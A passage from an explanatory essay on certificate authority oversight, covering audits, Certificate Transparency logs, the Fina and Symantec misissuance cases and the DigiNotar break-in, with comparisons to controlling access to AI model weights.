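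Scope causes subtler problems, because an auditor examines the systems that the CA presents and some exclusions are legitimate. The model report leaves out CAs that a third party runs and another auditor examines. An intermediate that can sign only for a limited set of names needs no outside audit, only checks by the CA above it.

Suppliers are harder to cover. If a CA rents space in a data centre, its auditor may exclude the supplier's controls and rely on a separate report about them. CPA Canada issued guidance on such exclusions in November 2025. A data centre engineer who can get close to the HSM might then be covered by neither audit. Members of the CA/Browser Forum discussed cloud providers and data centres in April 2026 but reached no concrete conclusions.

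The Baseline Requirements also set no consequence for a bad audit of the CA itself, because the Forum left the section on "Actions taken as a result of deficiency" blank. Each root program decides how to respond to exceptions in a CA's audit, and may ask for a repair plan, demand another audit or do nothing. However, if a partner checks applicants for a CA and the partner's auditor finds that it does not comply, the CA must stop using that partner.

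No published count seems to exist of how often auditors discovered problems before anyone else did, and the cases are mixed. Auditors found the gap in certSIGN's records, but a participant on Mozilla's tracker spotted the second defect at IdenTrust, and the defect at Let's Encrypt was found only after eight months. DigiNotar, the Dutch CA that intruders broke into in 2011, had also passed audits.

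A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because audits probably help most in cases the public is least likely to see. If an auditor finds a safe that one person can open alone and the CA quietly fixes the problem, the finding may never become public.

Root programs have several ways to make audits more reliable:

- **Licensing.** CPA Canada can withdraw a firm's enrolment, and an accreditation body can do the same to an ETSI auditor.
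- **Rejection.** A root program can refuse a particular auditor's work. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, which had audited the Chinese CA WoSign.
- **Automated checks.** The Forum requires reports to be searchable PDFs, with fingerprints in capital letters and no spaces or colons. Software in the Common CA Database can then compare the fingerprints and dates with its own records and flag a missing certificate or a gap between periods. It cannot tell whether the auditor tested the controls properly.
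- **More detailed reports.** Root programs can ask to see the tests behind an opinion.

For audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla plans to require CAs that serve websites to obtain the last of these, a Detailed Controls Report. The report must describe the boundaries of the systems, each control, how the auditor tested it, the result and any exceptions. The first reports for a full year will cover the period to the end of June 2028.

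The sample report is about 205 pages long, and nearly 60 of those pages cover tests of physical security, staff, computer access and the handling of CA keys. An ordinary audit letter gives only the conclusion.

The public will not normally see these reports. The model report limits its use to the CA, its customers and partners, browser makers, regulators and a few others. Mozilla expects to read a report only when it needs to, for example while investigating an incident. Apple proposed in March 2026 that a CA should hand over a report within 30 days of a request, but not publish it.

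There is a good case for restricting these reports, because they list weaknesses as well as rules, and root programs can use the details better than most readers. However, if root programs read the reports only after something has gone wrong, the reports will help to explain failures more than to prevent them. Mozilla hopes that the CA's own managers will read them and fix weaknesses earlier.

### Outside audits of AI developers

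AI developers have no shared criteria like WebTrust's for auditing access to weights, but lawmakers and companies have started to arrange other kinds of outside scrutiny.

Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, comes closest to the CA model. An annual audit does not necessarily cover access to weights. If the auditor tests a developer against its own written safeguards, as a WebTrust auditor tests a CA against its CPS, the audit covers weights only as far as the developer has made promises about them. Anthropic's two-party rule would be such a promise, and an auditor could check it after establishing what the rule covers.

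CAs must publish their audit reports even when the opinion is bad. If an AI developer's report went only to the developer and state officials, it might improve security, but customers and other governments would learn little from it.

California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors, much like CPA Canada's enrolment of firms that audit CAs. A registry can help a developer find a qualified auditor and help the public see who the auditors are, but the law or contract behind each audit determines whether the auditor examines access to weights and whether the results are published. It also matters who can remove an auditor, since without that power a registry would do little more than list auditors.

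Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Control over who can copy the weights could reasonably count as an internal control, but these terms do not single it out or specify how much of the auditor's work will be public. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Nobody has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over CAs, so a developer could dismiss its auditor without a comparable penalty.

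Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as part of a plan for controlling the pace of AI development, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators usually test what a model can do, so checking who can access its weights would have to be added to their task. What they may publish depends on the terms they agree with each company.

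An evaluator embedded all year could still see things that an annual auditor misses. The evaluator might notice that staff approve access requests without reading them, whereas an auditor would later find two valid approvals in the log. But an evaluator who shares an office with the staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. Accounting firms try to limit this by changing the partner in charge of an audit every few years.

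For weights, an auditor could avoid some of the sampling problem. A person usually has to compare each entry in a door log with video, but software can read file access records, so an auditor could check every request in the year for two approvals instead of picking 25. They would still need to confirm that the log was complete and that no administrator could read the files without creating an entry. An audit that excluded the developer's cloud provider would leave out some of those administrators.

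## Logging every certificate in public

An auditor examines records that the CA keeps, whereas Certificate Transparency (CT) gives the public a record that the CA does not control. The main browsers reject a website's certificate unless it comes with evidence that somebody has submitted it to logs that anyone can read. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the original design two years after the intruders at DigiNotar issued hundreds of rogue certificates.

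### From the CA to the browser

Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that watches the logs, outlined the process in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). With some details from the original design, it goes like this:

1. The CA signs a precertificate, which has the details of the certificate it intends to issue and a marker that makes browsers reject it.
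2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt all run some. To keep out junk, a log accepts only entries that lead back to a root on its published list.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the timestamps inside the finished certificate and signs it.
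5. The browser checks the timestamps when it checks the certificate. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires them from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators.
6. Services called monitors download every new entry and warn domain owners about certificates they did not expect.

The timestamps go inside the certificate, so the CA has to use a precertificate to collect them before the certificate exists. Laurie and colleagues treated a faulty precertificate as seriously as a faulty certificate, even if the CA never issued the final certificate.

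Public logging limits what a thief can do with a copied CA key. The thief can sign a certificate in private, but an up-to-date browser will refuse it unless the thief also logs it, where the domain's owner can find it. The protection works even if the CA is dishonest or has not noticed the theft.

Certificate logging has gaps. Under the original design, a thief could use a certificate for up to a day before it appeared in a log. Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop requiring timestamps if they have had no new list of logs for 70 days, so that old copies do not reject certificates from logs missing from their lists. Most non-browser software does not check for timestamps.

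### How a log proves it has not changed

A log operator might also cheat, for example by deleting an embarrassing entry, so CT logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left.

Real logs use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. For a toy version, suppose the rule for joining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, add the results, and keep the remainder after division by 97. Joining 12 and 45 gives 36 + 225 = 261, which leaves 67. A log with eight entries might look like this:

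| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | 12, 45, 7, 88, 31, 60, 23, 74 |
| Groups of two | 67, 73, 5, 51 |
| Groups of four | 81, 76 |
| Whole log | 41 |

The operator signs the last hash together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is the tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove this for the third entry (hash 7), the operator supplies three hashes: 88, 67 and 76. The checker joins 7 and 88 to get 73, then 67 and 73 to get 81, then 81 and 76 to get 41, which matches the tree head. The checker does not need to see the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,073,741,824 entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

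A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the tree head, with hash 81, when the log had four entries. To show that those four are still in place, the operator supplies only 76, the hash of the four newer entries. The monitor combines 81 with 76 to get 41, the current hash.

If the operator had secretly replaced the third entry with one whose hash is 8, the hash of the first four entries would become 96, and the hash of the whole log 86. To hide the change, the operator would have to find a number that gives 86 when joined to the monitor's saved 81. This is easy with the toy rule (85 works), but nobody can feasibly do it with SHA-256. When log sizes are not powers of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but never more than 31 for a log of this size.

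An operator could still keep two complete versions of a log, one for monitors and another for a victim, and each would pass its own tests. People can detect this by comparing tree heads, because the operator has signed both and no proof can show that they come from the same log. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted everyone who uses the logs to exchange tree heads. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Google also checks the logs' consistency itself, almost in real time.

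### What an entry shows

Each log entry includes the CA's signature and the chain of certificates up to a root. A reader can therefore be sure that a particular CA key signed a certificate for a particular name. The CA cannot plausibly deny that its key made the signature, although it can say that somebody stole the key.

Like the signature itself, a log entry does not show who used the key or who else could have. For claims about custody, the logs are therefore evidence only of past use. If a single employee could reach a CA's key, the logs would contain a rogue certificate signed with it, but they would not reveal the weakness before someone exploited it.

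Software cannot reliably tell which entries are wrong, because usually only a domain's owner knows which certificates they requested. The logs have exposed serious abuses, including those involving a partner of the CA Symantec, but only after somebody searched them.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The American company Cloudflare runs a free DNS resolver at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up names. Anyone who has a certificate for that address and can divert a user's traffic could impersonate the resolver and read or alter the answers.

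Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said its staff had been testing their live system and had entered the wrong address. The certificates looked odd because the one Cloudflare published named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the domain names on the twelve, such as test11.hr, did not exist.

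Fina had revoked nine of them by July 2025, some within minutes of issuing them. The other three were still valid on 3 September, when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a Mozilla discussion list, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. Someone had posted about them on the website Hacker News on 1 September, and Cloudflare had received two private reports, which its staff misclassified. Cloudflare began investigating on 3 September, after a report on a public mailing list about CT. Microsoft started blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the remaining three the next morning.

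Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It operates CT logs and sells (or gives) nobody a better excuse than its own customers have, since it also runs a monitor that warns them about unexpected certificates. Its staff blamed three failures:

- the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses;
- Cloudflare owns so many names that staff could not review every new certificate, and they had not built good enough filters;
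- because the alerts were so numerous, staff had not switched them on for all of Cloudflare's domains.

The discovery also depended on luck. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, and most DNS software does not check for timestamps. Even if Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, they would still have worked in DNS software that relied on Microsoft's list.

Cloudflare could not tell from the logs whether anyone had used the certificates. Fina wrote that the matching private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare had no way to verify this. It searched historical internet routing records and found no sign that anyone had hijacked the address, but it could not rule out interception closer to a user.

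### The logs in 2026

Until recently, a CA that issued an unlogged certificate broke no rule, but the certificate failed in browsers. In December 2025 Ayer found that 16 CAs had issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected because the CAs had used logs that were not yet ready or had copied the timestamps wrongly. None of them had to publish an incident report.

Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. It recommends, but does not require, logging the finished certificate too. On 1 June, DigiCert (2026) began logging all its public website certificates, including test certificates. Chrome's rule would not have covered Fina, because it applies only to CAs that Chrome trusts.

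Operators are also replacing the logs themselves. Aas (2025) wrote in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, and that its older logs cost close to seven figures a year to run. Those logs kept their entries in large databases, which slowed down or failed when many monitors read them at once. The new "static" logs store their contents as ordinary files of 256 items each, which are cheap to copy and serve. They also add each entry before returning its timestamp, which removes the day's delay. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* reports that one version takes about 0.7 seconds on average to do this.

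Let's Encrypt planned to close its older logs on 28 February 2026 and now runs only static ones. Chrome at first accepted static logs only if each certificate also had a timestamp from an older log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this condition, partly because many major monitors could now read the new format. Google no longer lists it.

The search service MerkleMap disagrees with the change. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, it announced that it would not support static logs, so its users will miss any certificate that appears only in those logs. It also argued that a database for the older design should cost at most $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud, though Let's Encrypt probably knows its own costs better than an outsider does.

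Logs fail fairly often. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, the log issued a timestamp but never added the entry. In another four, it produced inconsistent tree heads, and in one, an attacker compromised the log's private key. Ayer estimated that simpler designs and better safeguards against configuration mistakes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

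In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray, ruined a log called Yeti 2022. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that this had no effect on web users. Chrome requires timestamps from several logs because it expects some to fail. It also treats almost every failure as if it were deliberate, according to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. Outsiders often cannot tell an accident from an attempt to hide something, which is a reason for this policy even though it seems harsh on operators who have accidents.

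Old entries can disappear too. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months long, so its operator can eventually shut the log down. When Rick Roos of DigiCert announced the closure of several such logs in May 2026, Filippo Valsorda, who had proposed the static design, asked him to copy any unsaved ones to a public archive. A researcher who wants to know what a CA signed years ago may depend on such voluntary copying.

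Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a plan for certificates that consist mainly of an inclusion proof, so that a CA could not issue one without putting it in a public tree. Google aims to set up a root program for them in the third quarter of 2027. It also wants CAs to publish their proof that an applicant controls a domain, which would let outsiders check whether a certificate was issued legitimately.

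Google suggests that continuous outside monitoring could eventually replace annual audits. This is plausible for checking what certificates contain and how CAs vet applicants, but outside monitoring cannot show who opens the cage around an HSM. Unless CAs published evidence of that too, someone would still have to inspect the site in person.

### A public log for model weights

CT works because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so browser makers can require logging first. By contrast, a thief can run copied model weights privately, without anyone's acceptance, and the text they produce does not have to carry proof of where it came from, so no outsider can reject an unlogged use.

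A developer could still use a Merkle tree for its records of access to the weights, and publish the tree head every day without publishing the records. An auditor who later received the full records could recompute each tree head and detect any entry that somebody had changed or deleted after that head was published. This would improve on a door log that staff can edit, but it would not reveal an access that the system never recorded.

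Apple's Private Cloud Compute comes closer to a public log. The service runs AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device and is designed to keep the user's data secret even from Apple. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the service must have no privileged interface that would let Apple's engineers get around the privacy protections, even during a serious outage.

Apple logs the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, rather than each use of it. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, Apple promised to publish every production version and record it in an append-only public log. Before sending any data, the user's device asks the server for remote attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware about what software it is running. The device sends the data only if that software is in the log. 9to5Mac reported that researchers can compare the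 published files with the fingerprints in the log, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools to help them.

If the devices and the attestation work as described, Apple cannot give one group of servers a version of the software that copies users' data without first publishing that version. The log does not show that the listed software is harmless, since somebody has to study it and may miss a flaw. It also does not show who approved a release or what a server did with a particular request, and it cannot expose a fault in the hardware that makes the attestation.

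An AI developer could publish a similar log of the programs allowed to decrypt its weights. Outsiders could then see when the list changed. If the developer also published the programs, outsiders could check them for any function that exports the weights. The log would not cover unencrypted copies that already existed, or backups encrypted under another key.

It would also lack an independent check. Apple's customers own the data, and their devices will not send it to unlisted software, although Apple also writes the software on those devices. With weights, the developer owns the secret and normally runs the system that releases the wrapping key, so it could configure that system to accept an unlisted program, and no outsider's device would block the release. An outside organisation would need some control over the wrapping key for the log to bind the developer as CT binds a CA.

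## Letting partners use the key: Symantec

A public log shows which key signed a certificate, but not who asked for the signature. This mattered at Symantec, an American security company that was then one of the largest CAs. Symantec kept its main signing keys on its own systems, but for years it let staff at other companies decide what some of those keys signed.

Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and sold certificates under several brands, including Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. According to Google, Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones in January 2015.

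### Test certificates, 2009 to 2015

In September 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec attributed this to internal testing and at first counted 23 such certificates, covering five organisations. Sleevi (2015), writing for Google in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google's staff then found several more in the public logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec searched again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

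The practice went back to 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of problems whose accuracy Symantec confirmed. Some of Symantec's software testers could use old tools to request certificates, and the staff who normally checked applicants did not review these requests. Those staff also skipped steps when a request came from a colleague. Symantec dismissed three employees.

Most of the certificates were harmless because the domains did not exist. The testers' ability to get a signature at all was more worrying. Symantec's staff would have had access to the test certificates' private keys, so a dishonest tester who could also divert traffic could have impersonated a real website. Symantec's auditors reported that unauthorised employees were able to issue certificates, and the company closed the last of these gaps only in June 2016. Until then, a count of the people in Symantec's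 official trusted roles would have missed some of those who could use its keys.

Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016. It also asked for an outside audit of several of Symantec's claims, including the claim that employees could not have used the test tool to get certificates whose private keys they controlled.

### Four partners and one set of keys

A registration authority (RA) is a partner that checks applicants for a CA and may be able to trigger the issuance of certificates. Symantec used RAs in countries where it wanted local staff who spoke the language. It ended most of these arrangements between 2011 and 2014, leaving four partners that could issue website certificates: CrossCert in South Korea, Certisign in Brazil, Certsuperior in Mexico and Certisur in Argentina.

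A partner's employee logged in to Symantec's system, checked the applicant and approved the request, and Symantec's key then signed the certificate. Employees at these four companies, like the clerk in the opening example, didn't need to go near an HSM.

Outsiders could not tell from a certificate whether CrossCert had issued it. When asked whether a program could identify the certificates CrossCert had issued, Symantec (2017) replied that it could not. The nearest clue was the country code for Korea, but Symantec also handled Korean customers itself, and CrossCert had issued certificates with other country codes, against its own practice statement.

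Symantec could have given each partner its own intermediate. Anyone could then have counted a partner's certificates, and browsers could have rejected one partner's certificates without affecting the others. Because the partners shared Symantec's intermediates, doubts about CrossCert extended to Symantec.

### What Andrew Ayer found

On 19 January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer posted *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates* (Ayer, 2017), a list of suspicious certificates he had found in certificate logs. Four were for example.com, a domain owned by ICANN, which told Ayer it had not authorised them. Others covered domains such as test1.com and test2.com, most of which belonged to unrelated owners. Many named the applicant as "test", of "test" in Korea, and Ayer doubted that any such organisation existed.

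Symantec replied two hours later that it was investigating, and disabled the accounts of all CrossCert's issuing staff that evening. The next morning it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid. In its first report, a week after Ayer's post, Symantec (2017) confirmed 127 bad certificates, all issued by CrossCert. Twelve were for CrossCert's internal testing. Most of the others came from a service that let customers check whether browsers accepted a certificate before buying one. CrossCert had started the service without telling Symantec.

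Ayer's search was much quicker than an audit would have been. CrossCert issued most of the 127 certificates between October 2016 and January 2017. Its next yearly audit would have covered the period to June 2017, with the report due some months later.

### How each control failed

Symantec's software automatically stopped any request that contained certain words, including "test". A trained member of the partner's staff could remove the stop after looking into the request. CrossCert's managers authorised their staff to do this for the test certificates without consulting Symantec. Three of the four example.com certificates never triggered a stop, because they contained only the word "example".

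The system recorded every override, but when Mozilla asked whether Symantec ever reviewed the records, even occasionally, Symantec answered "No." The stops were frequent and mostly false alarms, so staff usually cleared them. In the statistics, a partner's employee who cleared dozens of stops properly and one improperly would have looked much the same as one who cleared them all properly.

Some of Symantec's other controls worked. Its system refused keys that were too short and certificates that lasted too long, and no partner could override those checks. Symantec also reviewed every month which partner staff had accounts, so it knew who could approve a certificate, but not whether those people had checked the applicant.

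For that, Symantec relied on the partners' yearly WebTrust audits. The table shows the problems with these audits and the results of Symantec's own review of the partners' work, which it reported in April 2017. The number reviewed is the sum of Symantec's counts of good and faulty certificates.

| Partner | Active certificates | Reviewed | Errors | Problems with its audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
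| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 | Some intermediates left out |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 | Outdated criteria; 2016 report late |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 | Unlicensed auditor until 2016, then a qualified opinion |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 | No Baseline Requirements audit |

Ernst & Young's Korean firm audited CrossCert and gave it a clean opinion for the year to June 2016. The auditor first told Symantec that CrossCert had not disclosed all the intermediates it could use. The auditor later said that CrossCert had supplied the full list but had cut the number to be tested to save money. The audit report did not mention the cut. An outsider noticed the gap by comparing the three intermediates in the report with those that had signed the bad certificates, which included GeoTrust and Thawte intermediates. Symantec had not made this comparison, though anyone could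 have.

The auditor had also checked only 25 certificates. If CrossCert had issued 10,000 certificates that year, including the 93 most recent ones made out to "test", a random sample of 25 would have had about a 21% chance of including at least one of the 93.

Symantec should have taken Certsuperior's audit more seriously. In 2016 Deloitte found that Certsuperior's published practice statement was illegible, that people outside trusted roles could see requests awaiting checks, and that unqualified staff scanned its network for weaknesses. Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix these faults, and a point-in-time audit then confirmed the fixes. But Symantec did not recheck the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime or tell Mozilla about Deloitte's opinion.

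Mozilla pointed out that the partners' audit failures also did not lead to a qualification in Symantec's own audit opinion. KPMG, Symantec's auditor, looked at whether Symantec had received its partners' reports, what opinions they contained and what Symantec planned to do about any problems. Symantec admitted that neither it nor KPMG had noticed that some required audits were missing. Readers therefore could not have learned from Symantec's opinion that Certisur had never had a Baseline Requirements audit.

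### Customers with their own intermediates

Under a separate programme called GeoRoot, Symantec signed intermediates for five large customers: Aetna, Apple, Google, Intel and UniCredit. These customers ran their intermediates on their own premises, so they could use the keys and also held them.

Symantec's audit reports noted two years in a row that the company lacked proper audits from some of these customers. The worst case was the Italian bank UniCredit, which repeatedly issued certificates that broke the Baseline Requirements. In 2016 Mozilla asked CAs to disclose all their intermediates and audits. Symantec said it had disclosed them all, but it had left out UniCredit, and it later called this an oversight.

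In July 2016 UniCredit produced an assessment that did not meet the WebTrust standard, and Symantec told it to stop issuing certificates. Symantec let it keep the key until the end of November, but only to sign its list of revoked certificates. In October UniCredit issued another certificate anyway, and Symantec revoked UniCredit's intermediate certificate.

When asked why it had not signed the revocation list itself, Symantec replied that it had no access to the private key. The bank's permission to issue certificates had ended in July, but the bank could still issue them until October. Mozilla thought Symantec should have revoked the intermediate as soon as it withdrew the permission.

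Aetna, an American health insurer, also took too long to produce audits, as Symantec later agreed. By April 2017 the Aetna, Intel and UniCredit intermediates had all expired or been cancelled.

### Capability, not intent

Symantec also ran intermediates for customers whose systems had to work with the American government's certificates. It did not have them audited against the Baseline Requirements, partly because it did not intend them for public websites. Mozilla replied that its policy "is based on capability, not intent". If an intermediate can issue website certificates that Firefox trusts, the CA must either restrict it technically or have it audited.

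Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, reported removing this issue from Mozilla's list for lack of evidence. Sleevi then reviewed Symantec's published documents. The practice statement allowed certificates with domain names, and some customers were issuing them for Windows servers, which need the same type of certificate as a website. The auditors had written that they did not examine the outside organisations that checked applicants. Markham put the issue back on the list four days later.

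Mozilla's rule works well for outsiders because they can check what an intermediate is capable of by reading the restrictions in its certificate, which is open to anyone. They can't see a company's intentions, which can also change.

The rule also covers powers that a CA grants by accident. From 2009, Symantec signed certificates linking its roots to the Federal Bridge, a hub that connects many American government CAs. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made every certificate in the government's network valid in browsers, including those from CAs that nobody had audited. Symantec said it had known of problems with the link since 2014. It did not tell Mozilla, and it let the last linking certificate expire in 2016.

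### Symantec's defence

Steve Medin, who managed certificate policy at Symantec, gave the company's fullest defence of the partner programme in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017). He listed the training, yearly exams, automatic stops and daily scans that applied to partners. CrossCert's staff had passed their exams, and their managers had overruled the controls. He also pointed out that all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so an auditor examining a year between those dates could not have found them.

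The argument about dates is correct for the 127, but it does not excuse the narrowed audit or the missing audits. Mozilla concluded that the other partners had avoided the same problems by luck, but gave Symantec credit for closing the partner programme quickly. Symantec announced the closure on 12 February, and the last partner stopped checking applicants for website certificates in April.

In March Google said the number of affected certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 were wrong and that they had caused "no consumer harm", according to Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates*.

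Google's figure is close to the four partners' total of 31,489 certificates, all of which were in doubt. Symantec's later review found errors in only 474 of the 23,010 it had checked, or about 2%. Many of the errors were spelling mistakes or out-of-date place names, and other certificates lacked enough paperwork. But for three of the partners, Symantec relied on the partners' own records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable. Google overstated the number of certificates known to be bad, but a CA sells assurance that its certificates are good, and Symantec could not show this for the rest.

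Medin and Sleevi also disagreed about revoking the doubtful certificates. Medin argued that mass revocation would disrupt many organisations, so a CA should reserve it for clear security risks. Sleevi replied by citing the revocation deadlines in the Baseline Requirements and asking whether Symantec thought it could ignore rules it disagreed with. The complaint about disruption was fair, since some customers had built Symantec certificates into devices and mobile apps that they would have to reprogram. Some website owners also told Google that it was punishing bystanders. But if disruption were a sufficient excuse, the largest CAs would have the least reason to follow the rules.

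### Distrust in stages

Google's first proposal, in March 2017, would have cut the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates to nine months in steps and removed the special display of the owner's name for at least a year. After complaints, Google offered a different plan in May, which Markham (2017) copied to Mozilla's discussion list in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*. Symantec would build new systems, and until browsers accepted them, an independent CA would check applicants and issue certificates on Symantec's behalf.

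Under Google's conditions for this replacement, the independent CA could not let partners check who controlled a domain. Its audits had to cover every place that held the keys, and each audit in the first year could cover at most 90 days. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla supported the general direction but doubted the choice of an outside CA. Her main concerns were about Symantec's third parties, so she would have preferred Symantec to do the work itself under extra audits.

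Symantec chose DigiCert for the role and then agreed to sell it the whole certificate business instead of building new systems. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final dates:

- On 1 December 2017, DigiCert would take over issuance.
- Around April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, when Google began to require logging.
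- Around October 2018, Chrome would reject everything from the old systems.

Mozilla planned similar steps in Firefox for May and October 2018. Google exempted the few intermediates that independent, audited organisations ran under Symantec's roots. The only remaining members of GeoRoot were Google itself and Apple, so the exemption seems to have helped the company that led the action. However, the stated reason for the exemption was that both companies had provided audits.

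The staged plan gave website owners more than a year to replace their certificates, but left users relying on doubtful ones in the meantime. The June 2016 cut-off reduced this risk, because outsiders could use the logs to find bad certificates issued after that date.

### What a CA may delegate now

The Baseline Requirements now apply one of Google's conditions to every CA. A partner may collect company documents or confirm an organisation's identity, but the CA itself must check that the applicant controls the domain or internet address. If the CA does this properly, a partner that does its own checks badly can get the wrong company name into a certificate, but cannot obtain a certificate for somebody else's website.

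The main exception is that a large customer can approve certificates for its own staff and servers, as long as the CA has confirmed that the customer owns the domain names.

The CA is responsible for its partners' work "as if the tasks had not been delegated". This rule was already in force in 2017, so Symantec was responsible for CrossCert's work all along, but it had no way to find out what CrossCert was doing.

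### Outsiders who run AI models

AI developers also let other organisations run their models. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In these arrangements the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, so the weights must be on those machines.

Some models run on government computers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That June, Anthropic announced models for American national security agencies that handle classified information. Outside evaluators usually send questions through an interface and don't need the weight files.

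The public can learn less about who at a host can read the weights than about who can read customers' questions. In 2025 Amazon stated in its Bedrock documentation that its own team owned and ran the accounts where it deployed the models, and that developers had no access to those accounts. Amazon gave this assurance to customers, who might not want a developer to see their data, but it also means that a developer could not simply log in to see who had opened its weights. The developer's contract may give it reports or the right to inspect, but such contracts are mostly private.

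Like CrossCert, evaluators who work through an interface can use the secret but don't hold it. The developer can close their accounts, as Symantec closed those of CrossCert's staff on the first evening. A cloud host is more like UniCredit, because it has a copy of the secret on its own premises.

### Which of Symantec's failures could recur

Several of these problems could also happen at a company that hosts model weights. Symantec's promises after 2015 covered a test tool that only its own employees could use, and it gave partners no extra training about test certificates. Similarly, Anthropic's two-party rule for access to weights may well apply to administrators at Amazon and Google, but its wording doesn't make this clear.

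An audit of a host could also leave out the accounts that hold a developer's weights. A large cloud company has auditors for its general security, but a developer that relied on the auditors' report without checking whether it covered those accounts could make the same mistake that Symantec made with CrossCert. Engineers at a host may also have emergency access to customers' systems, much as CrossCert's managers could clear a stop. A log of this access protects the weights only if somebody outside the engineers' team reads it, preferably somebody at the developer.

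A former host might keep a copy of the weights. Symantec's 2017 review found 340 active certificates that still depended on checks by partners it had dropped by 2014, and Symantec had no audits for any of those partners. Certificates eventually expire, but a forgotten backup of the weights would keep working.

Mozilla's capability rule would help with all of these. A developer that applied it to weights would list every organisation technically able to copy them, including those whose contracts forbid copying. The list would probably be longer than a list of authorised users, and it would be harder for outsiders to check, because no public certificate shows what a host's administrators can do.

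Some of the damage at Symantec could not happen with model weights. A CrossCert employee could create a certificate that browsers would accept as proof of a website's identity. An employee of a company that hosts a model could misuse it to produce output that may be harmful, but other people's software would not accept that output as proof of anything. A developer that discovered a careless host would therefore have no equivalent of Symantec's thousands of doubtful certificates to recheck.

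But a developer would find it harder to take back access to its weights. Symantec could end UniCredit's power to issue by revoking one certificate, even though the bank still had the key. A developer that controls the wrapping key can refuse to unlock the weights for a host in future, but the host's machines have to hold them unencrypted while the model runs, so someone could already have saved a copy. Researchers like Ayer would have no public log to search, so discovering misuse would depend on staff at the host or the developer.

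## Reconstructing misuse after a break-in: DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and the company never found out how many rogue certificates its keys had signed. Symantec's records had at least shown which certificates its partners approved. DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries and issued certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for Dutch government services such as vehicle registration.

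The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, gave the first findings within a week. A year later, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) set out the evidence in full and described what the investigators could not find out.

### Five weeks inside the network

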